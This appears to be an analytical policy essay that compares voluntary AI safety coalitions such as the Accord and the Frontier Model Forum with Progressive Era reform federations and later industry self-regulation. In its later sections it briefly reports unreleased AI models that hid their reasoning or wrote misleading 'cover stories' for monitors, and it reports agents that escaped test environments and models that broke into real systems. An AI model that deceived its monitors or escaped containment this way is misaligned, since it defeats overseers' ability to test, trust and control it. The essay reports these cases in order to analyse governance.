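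Anthropic also voluntarily discloses a good deal in its periodic risk reports. The 186-page August 2026 edition raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that a safeguard related to chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these reports but changed his mind because the company was revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose.

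The August report was less frank about the size of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up but put it at less than double, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

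The gap between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and reaching it is meant to be an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to the list of policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated the threshold itself, so it both set the threshold and decided whether its models had crossed it.

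METR published a broader study the same day, November 5. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic had given METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. The researchers estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the study that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

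Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can't tell how much METR's work influenced the decision, but the timing suggests it had some effect. As recently as September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, while his own company was speeding up.

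METR could publish a correction because it had access to the private version and control over its own conclusions. Both depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could decline requests for data, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is sensible in a race Anthropic wants to slow, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's summary.

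The terms have varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A less cooperative company could have used the same terms to block a critical review.

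Anthropic looks worse here partly because it gave METR access. A company that refused such access could make a rosier claim and no outsider could correct it, so the episode is poor evidence that Anthropic is less honest than its competitors.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, within a few months of promising at Seoul to write their own safety plans. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow such plans and to hire outside auditors. Legislators passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

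A company can oppose a bill without breaking a promise, since it can sincerely support safety plans but dislike a particular statute. OpenAI argued that Congress, not one state, should regulate frontier AI. The industry was also divided. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI later received a failing grade for safety.

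In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size, but the law gives a public authority some power over a promise that previously only the company could enforce.

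The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It advised Google DeepMind and OpenAI to make their policy positions consistent with their stated safety commitments.

People in the industry have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and says it wants a single national framework, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity and later signed the Accord for OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

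These sums are far larger than the Frontier Model Forum's safety research fund. They also indicate which rules the industry expected to be costly. Companies wrote letters against SB 1047 and investors paid to influence who would write the next law, but no developer is known to have opposed the voluntary pledges, which were not binding.

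## Which features separated the coalitions that constrained their members from those that did not?

Some of the reform federations' projects cost their members as little as the voluntary pledges seem to have cost AI companies, while others changed what employers, cities and manufacturers did for decades. Seven features could plausibly explain the difference:

- Worse without a deal: the people the scheme would bind expected something more expensive, such as lawsuits or a harsher law, if it failed.
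- Refusers in reach: someone had the power to penalize those who stayed out.
- Easy to check: an outsider could tell who was complying without making a difficult judgment.
- Outside checker: the people under inspection neither chose nor paid the inspector.
- Counterweight: a group such as a union could impose costs on the coalition.
- Outside money: the coalition did not depend on money from the people it meant to bind.
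- Edge over rivals: large members stood to gain if the rule also bound their competitors.

The list excludes becoming law because that is an outcome. If it counted as a feature, the comparison would show only that laws bind people. This exclusion makes "refusers in reach" the hardest feature to score, since every law reaches refusers once it exists. The scores count only power that someone held before any law passed, such as the power of courts already hearing injury suits, a legislature's clear authority over boilers, or Congress's power to tax.

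| Case | Worse without a deal | Refusers in reach | Easy to check | Outside checker | Counterweight | Outside money | Edge over rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Law; constrained factories more than coal mines |
| Hepburn antitrust bill | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No law |
| Union recognition | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No law; members went on refusing |
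| Council-manager charters | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Does not apply | Law in many cities; lasted decades |
| Utility commissions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Law; constrained competitors more than members |
| Boiler rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Law in most states; strong constraint |
| Hose couplings | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No law; few cities converted |
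| White phosphorus matches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Law; production ended |
| Consumers' League label | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Eighteen factories signed up |

The Hepburn bill scores a "yes" for reaching refusers because companies that did not register would have remained open to prosecution under the Sherman Act. Hose couplings score a "partly" for being easy to check because anyone with a gauge can test a thread, but nobody kept a central record of hydrants. Boilers score a "partly" for outside money because a state board wrote the first rules, but boiler makers campaigned to spread the engineers' code. The charters bound city politicians, who did not fund the National Municipal League and had no competitors in other cities.

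### What went with real constraint

Four of the schemes clearly changed what people did: compensation laws in manufacturing, council-manager charters, boiler rules and the match tax. They are also the only four in which someone had power over those who refused to take part and an outsider could easily check compliance. An inspector could see what pressure a boiler carried, and a tax collector could see whether a box of matches had its stamp.

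The other five cases lacked one or both of these features. Utility commissions had power over every company in their states but struggled to work out what a fair rate was. The Hepburn bill would have had the same problem, because officials would have had to decide which mergers were reasonable. Anyone could tell without expert help that August Belmont's subway refused to deal with unions, but the National Civic Federation could do nothing about it. The hose standard's backers and the Consumers' League also had no power over the cities and factories that ignored them.

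An outside checker seems to help only alongside these two features. All four successful schemes had one, but so did the utility commissions and the Consumers' League, whose agents inspected factories that had volunteered.

Employers asked for compensation laws and utilities asked for commissions because they feared something worse. But such fear was not always necessary, since match makers faced no comparable threat before Congress taxed their product.

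Reforms that gave large companies an edge over rivals tended to become law, but they did not always constrain the companies that wanted them. Workers' compensation, the match tax and utility regulation all gave large companies this edge, and all three became law. The utility laws, however, shut out competitors and left the companies considerable freedom over their own prices. Support from large companies might therefore be a sign that a new proposal will pass, and anyone judging it should then look closely at whom it binds.

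Counterweights had mixed effects. Unions pushed compensation benefits up once the laws existed, but the manufacturers who opposed the Hepburn bill defeated it. Most surprisingly, outside money had little connection with the results. The federation that promoted compensation depended on money from large employers, yet the laws still bound employers. The hose standard had a federal bureau behind it and no obvious conflict of interest, but most cities ignored it for years. Money probably had more influence on what a coalition investigated and published, as the utility study and the New York research bureau showed, than on whether a rule worked once it was in force.

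This pattern is suggestive at best. Whoever scores a historical case already knows how it ended, and a generous "yes" or a harsh "partly" could make the case fit the pattern. Seven features also make 21 possible pairs, so with only nine cases one pair could match the outcomes by luck. The charters are particularly doubtful, since a charter applies to a city's politicians simply because it is law, although the pattern still holds for the other three without them. Research on modern industries is a better test because it covers more firms and, in one case, includes a comparison group.

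### Responsible Care

The chemical industry launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish between individual companies, so a careful firm could not repair its reputation alone. Distrust of a whole industry seems to be the usual origin of such programs. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of several trade associations and found that they emerged in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

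The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the program, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes set out practices rather than results. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could have begun by reducing office paper waste. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form, but no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

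King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* examined 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The plants had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government each year, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

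The companies in the program were larger and better known than the others. Their plants emitted more than similar plants elsewhere, and they tended to work in the dirtier branches of the industry. A program to clean up an industry ought to attract the companies that most need to improve, so this does not by itself show that the program failed. But the members did not then improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly.

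A stricter model compared each company or plant with its own record and found a difference between members and non-members too small to distinguish from zero. This is a weak test because it relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the program made members worse, and more confident that it did not help. The models also explained only a small part of the difference in improvement between plants. In the members' defense, they may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990 and so looked dirtier than they were.

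The industry as a whole did much better than these findings suggest. Its emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. Almost all of that acceleration came from companies outside the program, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the pledge did some good, mainly by putting pressure on those companies.

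*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such programs go wrong: poor performers join to improve their image, members relax after joining, and outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), an Australian report, had already identified collective action problems of this kind in Responsible Care, which it considered a sophisticated scheme. The companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by improving public opinion without changing the plants' emissions.

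Responsible Care fits the historical pattern fairly well. Its members had a reason to want a deal, but nobody could penalize those that lagged, and the codes contained nothing definite for an outsider to check. King and Lenox could do their study because the emissions data were public, but the program did not hold any company to a particular figure. The program was already moving toward outside verification when they published. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that the research had helped the program achieve its promise, citing a federal government report.

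### Promises made to inspectors

Chemical companies made their promises to one another, but American regulators have also encouraged individual companies to police themselves and report their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied what happened after companies made such promises at industrial plants subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

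Many plants followed through, but those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to. An earlier paper by the same researchers, summarized in strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*, similarly found that self-policing could help companies with good records but was unlikely to reform those with a history of violations. Promises therefore had the least effect at the plants that most needed to change, and the Consumers' League label probably had the same weakness.

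The most directly relevant result for the seven features concerns inspection. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* reports Short and Toffel's finding that regulators' monitoring did more than their threats to make companies keep their promises. It quotes Short's suggestion that activists can add "another set of eyeballs". King and Lenox put more weight on penalties, but the two studies do not really conflict. Every plant in Short and Toffel's Clean Air Act study was already subject to a law with penalties, while the chemical association that King and Lenox studied had neither inspectors nor penalties.

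Short and Toffel also concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. Their study could not show how companies behave when no law covers the subject, and a developer that promises to contain its model tests is closer to that situation.

### Why nuclear operators listened to one another

The most encouraging modern case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over one hundred interviews, Rees found that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that the institute then became a powerful force for improvement.

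The utilities had a lot to lose. Ellis (2015) notes in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that companies ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and that the industry cancelled 97 and lost billions of dollars. Another accident anywhere could have shut down the remaining plants. Federal law also made the operators share the cost of a major accident. Devanney, a blogger critical of the government's inspectors, argues that this made every operator an insurer of the others. He adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory.

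The institute sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. Once a year it gathers the companies' chief executives in a closed session and shows them a ranking of all the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks at the bottom must face peers whose business he is endangering.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, added to the peer pressure because it could close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They also point out that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that regulation reduced competition between utilities. An operator that spent more on safety was less likely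 to lose customers to one that spent less.

The plants pay for the institute, so by a strict standard it has neither outside money nor an outside checker. But a plant cannot choose or replace its inspectors, and the other operators have a strong financial interest in an honest report. The fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories were in much the same position. Letting each company pick its own inspectors seems to be a greater danger than having the industry pay for them.

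The evidence for the institute's success is weaker than the chemical data. Because the institute inspects every plant, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Rees relied heavily on interviews, and Ellis had run the institute before he gave his talk. The government also tightened its rules and enforcement after the accident, so it is hard to tell how much credit the institute deserves. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit to earlier protest movements against new plants, whose members learned enough engineering and law to act as a counterweight by finding the faults in particular reactors.

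Even Ellis doubted that others could copy the institute, and he used the title of his talk to ask why they could not. King's later list of what effective programs share is more hopeful: outside groups or a threat of government regulation to discipline members; impartial checks, often by third parties; and a forum in which members can change the rules. The Progressive Era cases suggest something close to the first two.

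### Does voluntary action prepare the way for law or forestall it?

A coalition that fails to constrain its members might still be useful if it leads to a law that does. The engineers' boiler code gave state legislatures a text they could adopt without hiring their own experts. The Consumers' League learned what to ask of factories by running its label, and later drafted laws on hours and wages. OSHA wrote Underwriters Laboratories into its workplace rules. Similarly, AI companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and a year later California required large developers to do so.

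In all these cases, pressure also came from people outside the coalition or from deadly accidents. Boilers killed people, and Florence Kelley's allies campaigned for years. Several signers of the Seoul promise still opposed the stricter California bill. Voluntary work seems able to make a law easier to write, but it doesn't secure the votes to pass it.

A voluntary coalition can also reduce the demand for a binding constraint. Minnesota's unions, for example, set aside their campaign for tougher liability laws and still had no compensation law in 1911. The National Civic Federation's Welfare Department let employers offer benefits without recognizing a union. The Federation's utility study was meant to head off public ownership, and the commission laws that followed, a milder measure than public ownership, blocked new city plants in Wisconsin.

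Experiments on public opinion suggest how this might work. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019), researchers asked people whether they supported strict environmental rules, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then told people that companies were regulating themselves and asked again. Some of the companies' promises were demanding (containers with 70 percent recycled content) and others were weak (30 percent). In some versions half the companies took part, and in others all did.

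Self-regulation could be an effective strategy for the companies, and the number taking part mattered more than how much they promised. A weak pledge signed by a whole industry may therefore take more pressure off its members than a strong pledge signed by half of it. This is worrying for anyone who hopes a modest pact with famous signatures will be a first step. The evidence is limited because it comes from people answering questions about packaging, not from voters watching a dangerous industry over several years, and another accident could quickly revive voters' interest in a law. Nobody appears to have measured whether the Accord changed support for AI regulation.

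The Accord could lead to a law or leave its signers to police themselves. The signers left room for a law based on its steps, but Basu summed up the terms of the White House meeting as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. An outcome between the two is also possible. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article that favors industry self-regulation, presents it as a benefit that Congress could later write such standards into law and use them to override state rules that conflict or go too far. A state with stricter rules than the industry's own would then face the federation's utility strategy again.

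### Scoring the Accord and the Frontier Model Forum

The table applies the seven features to the two coalitions as they stood in early December 2026.

| Feature | The Accord | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Worse without a deal | Partly: state laws and public anger, but few penalties so far | Partly: the same pressures |
| Refusers in reach | No: Microsoft and Amazon stayed out freely | No: outsiders miss only shared information |
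| Easy to check | Partly: the hiring of an auditor, but not the quality of controls | No: members promise little that is specific |
| Outside checker | No: each company hires its own auditor | No: nobody checks |
| Counterweight | No: no signer has opposing interests except perhaps the government | No: only developers can join |
| Outside money | No: each company pays its own costs | No: members fund it, though philanthropists added to its research fund |
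| Edge over rivals | Partly: only if the steps become law | No: it binds nobody |

Neither coalition scores a yes on any feature. The most generous score is the "partly" for facing something worse. American manufacturers in 1910 faced fast-rising legal costs. AI developers face modest fines under California law, the risk of more state laws and a worried public, but no penalty is known to have followed even the break-ins of 2026. A large accident could change this score faster than it could change the others.

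The Accord has no power over a company that refuses to sign. Microsoft and Amazon are not known to have suffered for staying out, and the signers could not easily punish them. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit how far companies in an industry can penalize one another for breaking a collective agreement, and *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance of AI. A hose maker used antitrust law against the fire insurers in 1911.

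The Accord is easier to check than the 2023 pledges because it sets deadlines. But an outsider who found that a company had missed a deadline could not compel it to act, just as outsiders could not make Belmont's subway recognize a union. It is harder to judge whether a company's controls are good enough. The Accord lets each developer decide what its controls are supposed to do, much as Responsible Care's codes let each chemical company choose its own targets.

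The auditors are the Accord's most promising feature, but their independence is its weakest point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the agreement but points out that it does not say who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls. It could also leave the biggest risks out of the audit contract, and customers might mistake a favorable report for approval of the whole system. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

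Desai's firm sells such assessments, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. But her argument does not depend on that interest, and it is consistent with the contrast between the nuclear institute and the Accord. An AI developer that dislikes its auditor can hire another, whereas a nuclear plant cannot replace its inspectors.

The case for scoring the government as a counterweight is weak, because a counterweight needs opposing interests and the administration prefers to let the companies police themselves. By contrast, the miners who forced John Mitchell out of the National Civic Federation wanted something that its employers did not want to give. The companies do at least answer to someone in the room, since Stan reports that Andrew Ferguson and two other vice chairs attended the December meeting at which the companies agreed to their deadlines.

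The Accord does not currently bind its signers' competitors, but the signers could gain an edge over them if its steps became law, because teams, auditors and board committees are a small expense for Google and a large one for a start-up. Desai warns that smaller firms might be unable to afford assessments, which would leave gaps in the market. In the Progressive Era, such an advantage was the feature most reliably associated with passing a law, so it may be the most likely way for the Accord to lead to a statute, though it would also be a reason to read that statute carefully.

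The Frontier Model Forum scores even lower, but it may not need these features for the work it does best. King and Lenox distinguish between promises a company would rather not keep and information it is glad to have. The forum's warnings about weaknesses in models are information that companies are glad to have, so it can do good without constraining anyone, as the fire chiefs' conventions presumably did when they traded advice on adapters. Its members would need a different kind of organization to hold one another to a promise that required them to give up a model launch.

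## How far does the comparison hold for frontier AI?

Rules that worked on boiler makers and factory owners may not work on AI developers. AI changes faster than boilers did, its worst harms may have no precedent, and a few companies lead the field while competing with China. Some of these differences matter less than they first seem. Two serious differences are that nobody can yet test an AI model as reliably as an inspector could test a boiler, and that no group outside the companies has shown the kind of power over them that courts and unions had over employers.

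### Reform took years, and AI changes in months

The Grover shoe factory exploded in 1905, and the engineers' boiler code appeared ten years later. If an AI safety code took that long, developers would be selling very different products by the time it appeared. METR estimated that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that such rapid change makes any audit before release "a moving target".

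But reformers could move faster than the boiler code suggests. Massachusetts had compulsory boiler rules within two years of the explosion, and nine states passed compensation laws in 1911 alone. The engineers also kept revising their code. The first edition had 114 small pages, according to ASME, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000. More than 800 volunteers now work on it.

City charters, by contrast, lasted because the council-manager plan settled who could hire and dismiss the manager and left policy to each new council. An AI law could similarly name an inspector and authorize the inspector to update the tests. A statute that listed dangerous capabilities would probably be out of date within a year or two.

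Voluntary action does start faster than legislation. Zuckerberg had the idea for the Accord about a week before the companies signed it.

### Insurers could count boiler explosions

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in March 1881, took these figures from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which counted 47 explosions in sawmills and other woodworking mills and 18 in locomotives and fire engines. With figures like these, an insurer could charge a sawmill more than a brewery and send an inspector to the worst risks.

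The same company, now called HSB, has designed insurance against AI lawsuits for small businesses, which partner insurers are to add to their own policies once regulators approve it. HSB's examples are a person who slips on condensation from an AI-controlled air conditioner and an appliance store whose chatbot gives bad instructions for installing a dishwasher. Insurers can learn to price ordinary accidents like these.

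Many insurers are avoiding even those. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the companies that received approval. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers see the risks as too broad, diverse and obscure to price correctly. But in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers now cover some losses explicitly and exclude others, while older policies may cover still others without mentioning AI.

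Catastrophes are harder to insure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects existing policies to cover most small AI losses but concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against a catastrophe. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, and commercial insurers seem willing to cover at most about $20 billion for any one company. Insurers also refused to cover nuclear power plants in that industry's early years. They began only after the government intervened, and then made serious efforts to model the risk.

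This weakens the comparison with workers' compensation and Underwriters Laboratories, where insurers made carelessness expensive. It matters less for the other cases, because no insurer drove the ban on white phosphorus matches, and American nuclear operators began inspecting one another after a single accident.

A more troubling difference is that Progressive reform usually came after people had died. Thousands of boilers had exploded before Massachusetts acted. If the first great AI accident is bad enough, nobody will have a chance to learn from it. The break-ins of summer 2026 were closer to near misses. They brought the companies to the White House within weeks, but the result was a pledge that nobody can enforce.

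### An inspector could test a boiler

Unlike boiler inspectors, who knew what to look for, AI evaluators often disagree about what to look for. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that what to measure in AI is more contested than the outcome of a drug trial or the standard for a safe aircraft. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Better access does not always make the evidence clear. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its study had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

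Another difference is that the products covered by Progressive Era standards, such as boilers, could not tell when they were being inspected. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that people familiar with the most advanced internal models described some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models. If the accounts are right, a model could pass a test because it recognized the test.

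Boiler testing was once immature too, and makers of rubber-covered wire argued with Underwriters Laboratories for five years about what counted as good wire. AI tests may mature in the same way, although wire changed little during those years and AI systems are changing quickly.

In the meantime, an inspector can check how a company behaves more easily than they can predict what its model might do. Anthropic's models got into real systems partly because a configuration error had connected a test to the internet. An engineer could look for that error without determining the model's intentions. An inspector could also find out whether a company's safety team has ever delayed a release.

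Even those checks depend on who carries them out. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are running, under four political scenarios, and rates industry self-regulation the weakest scenario. Three of the mechanisms cannot work under self-regulation because each needs a trusted outside party to verify what a company reports. This result depends partly on how the paper defines self-regulation, which excludes independent auditors and accredited laboratories. An industry that set up such bodies could do better.

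### A handful of companies

The fire chiefs had to persuade about 8,000 cities and towns to change their hose couplings, while the White House needed six companies to sign its voluntary AI commitments. A small group can agree quickly, and its members can watch one another, which is one reason the nuclear operators' institute had an easier job than the chemical industry's program. In this respect, AI companies have better prospects than most of the reform federations did.

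A small group can also agree on things that hurt everyone else. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

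Any harm to subscribers is hard to see so far, because METR's study ran to the end of October and found Anthropic speeding up. But the worry about private agreements is still reasonable. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, and the big companies behind the Hepburn bill of 1908 also wanted advance protection for their agreements. The utility commissions are probably the best warning of how such a bargain can go wrong, because they kept out competitors more reliably than they controlled prices.

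A company can also slow down on its own, and the subscribers say they would not mind that. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. But in July, senior staff at several AI companies had signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They asked the government to support a global effort instead.

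### States could copy one another, and China is a rival

American states made it easy for one another to adopt the boiler code. In 1916 ASME set up a committee only for representatives of states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to, according to its *Standards and Certification Chronology*. In 1919 seven chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The board quotes its founder, Carl Myers of Ohio, as wanting "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". The United States and China have nothing like this for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that strict rules in one country are hard to enforce because developers can move to another.

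States competed with one another too, so it took a federal tax to end the production of white phosphorus matches. The United States and China have no common legislature that could pass such a tax.

The early history of nuclear weapons is a closer parallel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. After 1945 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. According to one account in the review, a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons became possible later, once both countries were vulnerable and each could gain from the limits. China would probably reject an AI agreement that froze an American lead.

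Trade offers a more hopeful way to spread safety rules across borders, at least ordinary ones. Every Canadian province has adopted parts of the boiler code, and more than a quarter of the manufacturers that ASME accredits to make pressure parts are outside the United States and Canada. Foreign companies presumably follow an American code to sell to people who require it. Trade would work less well for AI models with published weights, because anyone can download them.

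Competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause by American companies alone, but a weak one against outside audits, published safety plans or properly sealed test environments, because none of these would slow a developer much.

### Who could play the unions' part?

Unions pushed up compensation benefits, and the miners walked out of the National Civic Federation. Several groups could put similar pressure on AI companies.

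Employees know the most about what happens inside AI companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees told her they feared executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

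Employees also have real power, because California does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Trout recalls that more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit in 2023 after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days. But the employees used their power to bring back their boss, and many AI employees probably own shares that would lose value in a long pause. Staff who want to slow down have not yet made a comparable threat in public.

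State governments have the legal power that employees lack. California can fine a developer that breaks its safety framework, and other states could copy the law, as they copied Wisconsin's utility commission. But the White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage, so they aren't applying the pressure that fire insurers once did. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that they instead make good risk management a condition of full coverage, as they already do for cybersecurity. Their withdrawal could still help if businesses that cannot insure an AI product start asking its developer for better evidence of safety.

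Customers otherwise look like a weak counterweight. The subscribers who sued want faster progress, or at least object to a coordinated slowdown, so their lawsuit opposes one kind of caution. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, did argue that private agreements between companies should not control AI safety. Too few shoppers cared about factory conditions for the Consumers' League label to succeed, and there may likewise be too few AI subscribers who care about safety.

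The Reuters/Ipsos poll showed that voters are worried about AI, but one issue rarely decides an election. New Yorkers who voted out Mayor Mitchel in 1917 were angry about schools, the railroad deal and the war. A ballot measure lets voters decide a single issue, as Missouri's did in 1926 when they approved the compensation law their state had lacked for years.

### Nine cases from one country

The historical evidence also has weaknesses. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, and choosing them for contrast made the pattern look cleaner. Counterexamples are easy to find. State child labor laws had power over refusers and a fairly simple test, but they worked badly because the states employed too few inspectors to enforce them.

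All nine cases are also American. Germany had broad social insurance before American states had compensation laws, and many European countries banned white phosphorus matches before the United States acted against them. Reform federations may have mattered in the United States mainly because its government was weak. If so, they are more relevant to AI, since Washington is again relying on companies, but this also suggests that another country could regulate AI without such a coalition.

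Historians still disagree about why the American laws passed. Kolko thought big business wanted them, while Sanders credited farmers' representatives. The disagreement matters more for features that depend on motives, such as the fear of something worse, than for whether an inspector could read a pressure gauge.

Hatz notes that scholars of the nuclear analogy face similar problems, including having only one case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise. She argues that a comparison can still be useful when the two subjects differ, because we can learn from why an old policy would fail for AI. Her argument seems to apply to the reform federations too.

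The objections affect the seven features differently.

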